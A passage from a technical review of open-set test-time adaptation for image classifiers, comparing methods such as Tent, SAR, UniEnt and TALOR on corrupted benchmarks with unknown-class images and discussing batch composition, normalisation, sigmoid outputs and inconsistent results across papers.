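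A vision transformer adapted with SAR did much better, with an AUROC of 68.5% and an accuracy of 53.7%. Li and Shelhamer don't report results for the same transformer without adaptation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from SAR. The choice of network alone can make a large difference. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared frozen networks on an open-set recognition task, using the highest softmax probability as the score, and AUROC was 60.1% for a ResNet-50 and 84.5% for CLIP's vision transformer.

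Transformers don't always separate known from unknown inputs well, though. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned one on Tiny ImageNet and tested it on Tiny-ImageNet-C, with ImageNet-O-C as the unknown data. Its AUROC was 48.5% before adaptation, and none of the nine adaptation methods they applied raised it above 52.9%.

### More unknown images, mixed in or in bursts

A deployed camera won't supply equal numbers of known and unknown images in every batch. Li and Shelhamer therefore varied the unknown share of each ImageNet-C batch from 25% to 75%. In a separate test, they sent one, two or three batches of only unknown images after each batch of known ones. The stream is 50% unknown overall with one such batch and 75% with three, so the two tests can be compared at those shares. The table shows accuracy on known images without rejection.

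| Method | 25%, mixed | 50%, mixed | 50%, bursts | 75%, mixed | 75%, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 7.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| OSTTA | 40.1 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 35.0 | 35.1 |
| UniEnt | 36.7 | 35.5 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 32.5 |
| UniEnt+ | 37.5 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| SAR, batch normalisation | 29.6 | 26.3 | 13.9 | 18.4 | 19.2 |
| SAR, group normalisation | 35.3 | 30.2 | 31.4 | 28.7 | 31.4 |

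Li and Shelhamer conclude that models with batch normalisation suffer much more from mixed batches than from bursts. However, when the overall percentage of unknown images was equal, OSTTA and both versions of UniEnt had almost the same accuracy in both tests. The decline looks smaller with bursts mainly because the burst test starts at 50% unknown images, while the mixed-batch test starts at 25%.

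In the burst test, known images share their batches only with other known images, so unknown ones can't distort the batch statistics. If distorted statistics caused most of the loss, accuracy should have been clearly higher with bursts, but it wasn't. Either the gradient steps do most of the harm, or batches made up entirely of unknown images produce worse steps that cancel the benefit of clean statistics.

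At 75% unknown images, detection was worse with bursts than with mixed batches. AUROC was 34.5% against 39.2% for Tent, 38.8% against 41.9% for OSTTA, and 50.6% against 53.6% for UniEnt. Batch statistics can explain this. In the earlier example, known images average 0 in a channel and unknown ones average 4, both with variance 1. Normalising an evenly mixed batch puts the two averages at −0.89 and +0.89. Normalising a batch of only unknown images moves their average to 0, which is also the average of known images in their own batches, so a detector can no longer use the difference in averages to tell them apart.

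Detection didn't always get worse as the share of unknown images grew. UniEnt's AUROC rose from 47.2% to 53.6% as that share increased from 25% to 75% in mixed batches, perhaps because UniEnt had more unknown images to train on.

Lee, Lee and Lee varied the proportion of unknown images on CIFAR-100-C, using house numbers as the unknowns. Tent's accuracy fell from 42.0% with one unknown image for every four known ones to 22.0% with seven for every four. STAMP's AUROC varied erratically, from 47.6% with two unknown images for every four known ones to 90.2% with three for every four. On CIFAR-10-C, reducing the batch size from 200 to 50 cut Tent's accuracy from 78.1% to 31.6%, while UniEnt lost only one point.

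### Normalisation layers

Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute their statistics within a single image, so other images in the batch can't affect its prediction during the forward pass. Unknown images can then harm predictions on other images only through the gradient steps.

As the unknown share grew from 25% to 75%, SAR's accuracy fell by 11.2 points on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and by 6.6 points on one with group normalisation, but rose by 1.1 points on a vision transformer with layer normalisation. This suggests that batch statistics contribute to the damage, at least for SAR. But the transformer differs from the ResNets in far more than normalisation, and SAR's results aren't consistent. With batch normalisation and an equal mix, its accuracy is 26.3% in this test and 31.0% in the near/far comparison. It also did worse with short bursts (13.9%) than with long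 ones (19.2%), which contamination would not explain.

### Sigmoid instead of softmax

Li and Shelhamer's baseline replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, so the outputs no longer have to sum to one:

$$q_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l_c}}$$

For logits of (−2, −3, −3), softmax gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the first class looks like a reasonable choice. The sigmoids give 0.12, 0.05 and 0.05, and these low values can indicate that no class fits.

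This also changes what entropy minimisation does. The entropy of one sigmoid output and its derivative are

$$h(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q), \qquad \frac{dh}{dq} = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The derivative is positive when $q$ is below 0.5, so lowering the entropy pushes $q$ towards 0. An unknown image with only low outputs therefore moves towards "none of these", whereas softmax would push it towards a class. An image of a dog in thick fog with an output of 0.4 for "dog" also moves towards "none of these", which could reduce accuracy.

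Before deployment, Li and Shelhamer retrained the model's last layer on the source data, which kept accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 at 93.9%. Without retraining, accuracy dropped to 89.3%. Adaptation then took no longer than with softmax.

On CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, the sigmoid version of Tent had an OSCR of 74.7%, against 63.7% for ordinary Tent, and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. It used no filter and came close to UniEnt's 77.4%. Part of the gain was there before adaptation, since the sigmoid raised the unadapted model's OSCR from 68.4% to 71.0%.

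The sigmoid raised Tent's best mixed accuracy from 62.0% to 74.8% when the score was the highest output, but lowered it from 65.0% to 61.4% when the score was entropy. Sigmoid entropy is low when one class has an output near 1 and the rest are near 0, but it is also low when every output is near 0, so it can't separate a clear image of a dog from an obvious unknown.

On ImageNet-R with ImageNet-O as the unknown data, the sigmoid made Tent worse overall. It raised AUROC from 51.4% to 56.6% but cut accuracy from 41.0% to 33.3%, and OSCR fell from 29.2% to 24.4%.

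### Rankings that change with the data

The order of the existing methods also reversed on ImageNet-R. SoTTA had the highest AUROC (78.0%) and OSCR (31.8%), although it had collapsed on ImageNet-C and tied with Tent for the lowest OSCR on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers. UniEnt fell below Tent, with an AUROC of 39.2% and an OSCR of 24.5%.

A difference in style may explain UniEnt's result. The known-class images in ImageNet-R are renditions, while the unknown-class images in ImageNet-O are photographs, like the data used to compute the source prototypes in UniEnt's filter. If the filter classifies renditions as unknown and photographs as known, UniEnt trains on both groups in the wrong direction. Li and Shelhamer didn't test this explanation.

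Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with video. They took a model trained on human actions and tested it on cartoon characters, with kitchen recordings as the unknown clips. AUROC was 22.5% before adaptation, 31.9% with UniEnt, and 63.4% with ROSETTA added to AEO.

Changing only the unknown images can also change the ranking. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested a vision transformer on ImageNet-C with six sources of unknown images. It tuned each competing method on the first combination of data and kept those settings for the rest, as a developer would have to. EATA's accuracy on the same known images was 55.8% when the unknown images came from SSB-Hard, whose classes are closely related to the known ones, but 17.7% when they were textures. The unadapted model scored 49.8% throughout, and UniEnt ranged from 44.2% to 59.5%.

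Their own method, TALOR, uses no gradient steps. It separates the directions in each feature vector that the classifier's weights amplify most from the rest. It then uses the rest to estimate how far the corruption has moved the amplified part, and subtracts that estimate. Adding TALOR to the unadapted transformer raised accuracy to 55.9% and AUROC from 68.0% to 83.5%. UniEnt averaged 56.7% accuracy and 76.7% AUROC. These figures still need an independent check, but they suggest that some of the benefit of adaptation is available without training on any test image.

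### One method, several scores

The same method often gets very different results in different papers. On CIFAR-100-C with house numbers, Tent's accuracy is 54.7% in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 20.8% in Lee, Lee and Lee's. Both groups report the same accuracy for the unadapted model and the same network, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. On CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, ROSETTA's AUROC is 93.8% in its own paper and 85.1% in Hu and colleagues' rerun. EATA's AUROC is 84.3% in one of these two papers and 55.4% in the other.

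Some differences between Li and Shelhamer's results and Zhao and colleagues' clearly come from resetting the model. The two groups probably used the same weights, since their unadapted CIFAR models match to within 0.01 points on accuracy, AUROC and OSCR. But Li and Shelhamer reset the model for each corruption, and Zhao and colleagues didn't. With resets, Tent was more accurate (85.3%, against 79.4% without them), but UniEnt detected unknown images less well (87.2% against 92.3%). Resets erase accumulated errors, but also what UniEnt has learned about house numbers.

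On ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O-C, Tent raised accuracy from 28.2% to 45.8% in Zhao and colleagues' tests but lowered it from 18.2% to 5.6% in Li and Shelhamer's. The starting accuracies differed because Zhao and colleagues used a network trained for robustness to corruption. Tent can therefore collapse, but it doesn't with every model.

### Beyond corrupted photographs

Nearly all these tests use synthetic corruptions, which may favour the methods being tested. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that methods that update normalisation layers did much better on corruptions than on natural shifts or fine-grained classes. Tent, SAR, OSTTA and UniEnt all update these layers.

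Studies of natural data cover only parts of the problem. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on one collection of face photographs on another and found that adaptation brought gains of up to 11.34%. Tent and SAR worked best when the new images were clean, and SHOT worked best when they were noisier than the training images. The tests included no unknown expressions.

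For road scenes, Zhao and colleagues treated pixels outside the labelled classes as unknown. Adding UniEnt to Tent lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions by at most 0.14 points, and they report no figure for detecting the unknown pixels. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found serious weaknesses in detecting unknown objects in fog, heavy rain and poor light, but it tested models built to segment such objects, not methods that adapt.

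Unknown inputs in medicine may differ in kind from those in image benchmarks. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) points out that unknown cases in the clinic are ambiguous or rare seizures, rather than whole image classes that a researcher has held back. Adding images of house numbers to a set of animals and vehicles is a poor way to simulate such cases.

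Even among photographs, using house numbers as the unknown inputs exaggerates the differences between methods. With house numbers, the AUROC of ten adapted models ranged from 55.4% to 96.2% on CIFAR-10-C. On Hu and colleagues' split of the CIFAR classes into known and unknown, the same methods all scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. Updating only the normalisation statistics gave 62.1% on this harder split, more than Tent, OSTTA or ROSETTA.

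The usual stream also arrives in batches, mostly of 64 to 200 images, and most of the methods above need a batch to compute their statistics or fit their filters. *Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models* (Sreenivas and Biswas, 2024) presents a benchmark in which images arrive one at a time.

Tests with equal numbers of known and unknown images don't show how often a detector's rejections would be wrong when unknown images are rare. In Li and Shelhamer's test, UniEnt accepted 61.3% of the unknown images, which were house numbers, when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the known ones. In an evenly mixed stream of 10,000 images, it would reject 250 known images and about 1,930 unknown ones, so 11% of its rejections would be wrong. If only 1% of the stream were unknown and the error rates stayed the same, it would reject 495 known images and 39 unknown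 ones, so 93% of its rejections would be wrong.
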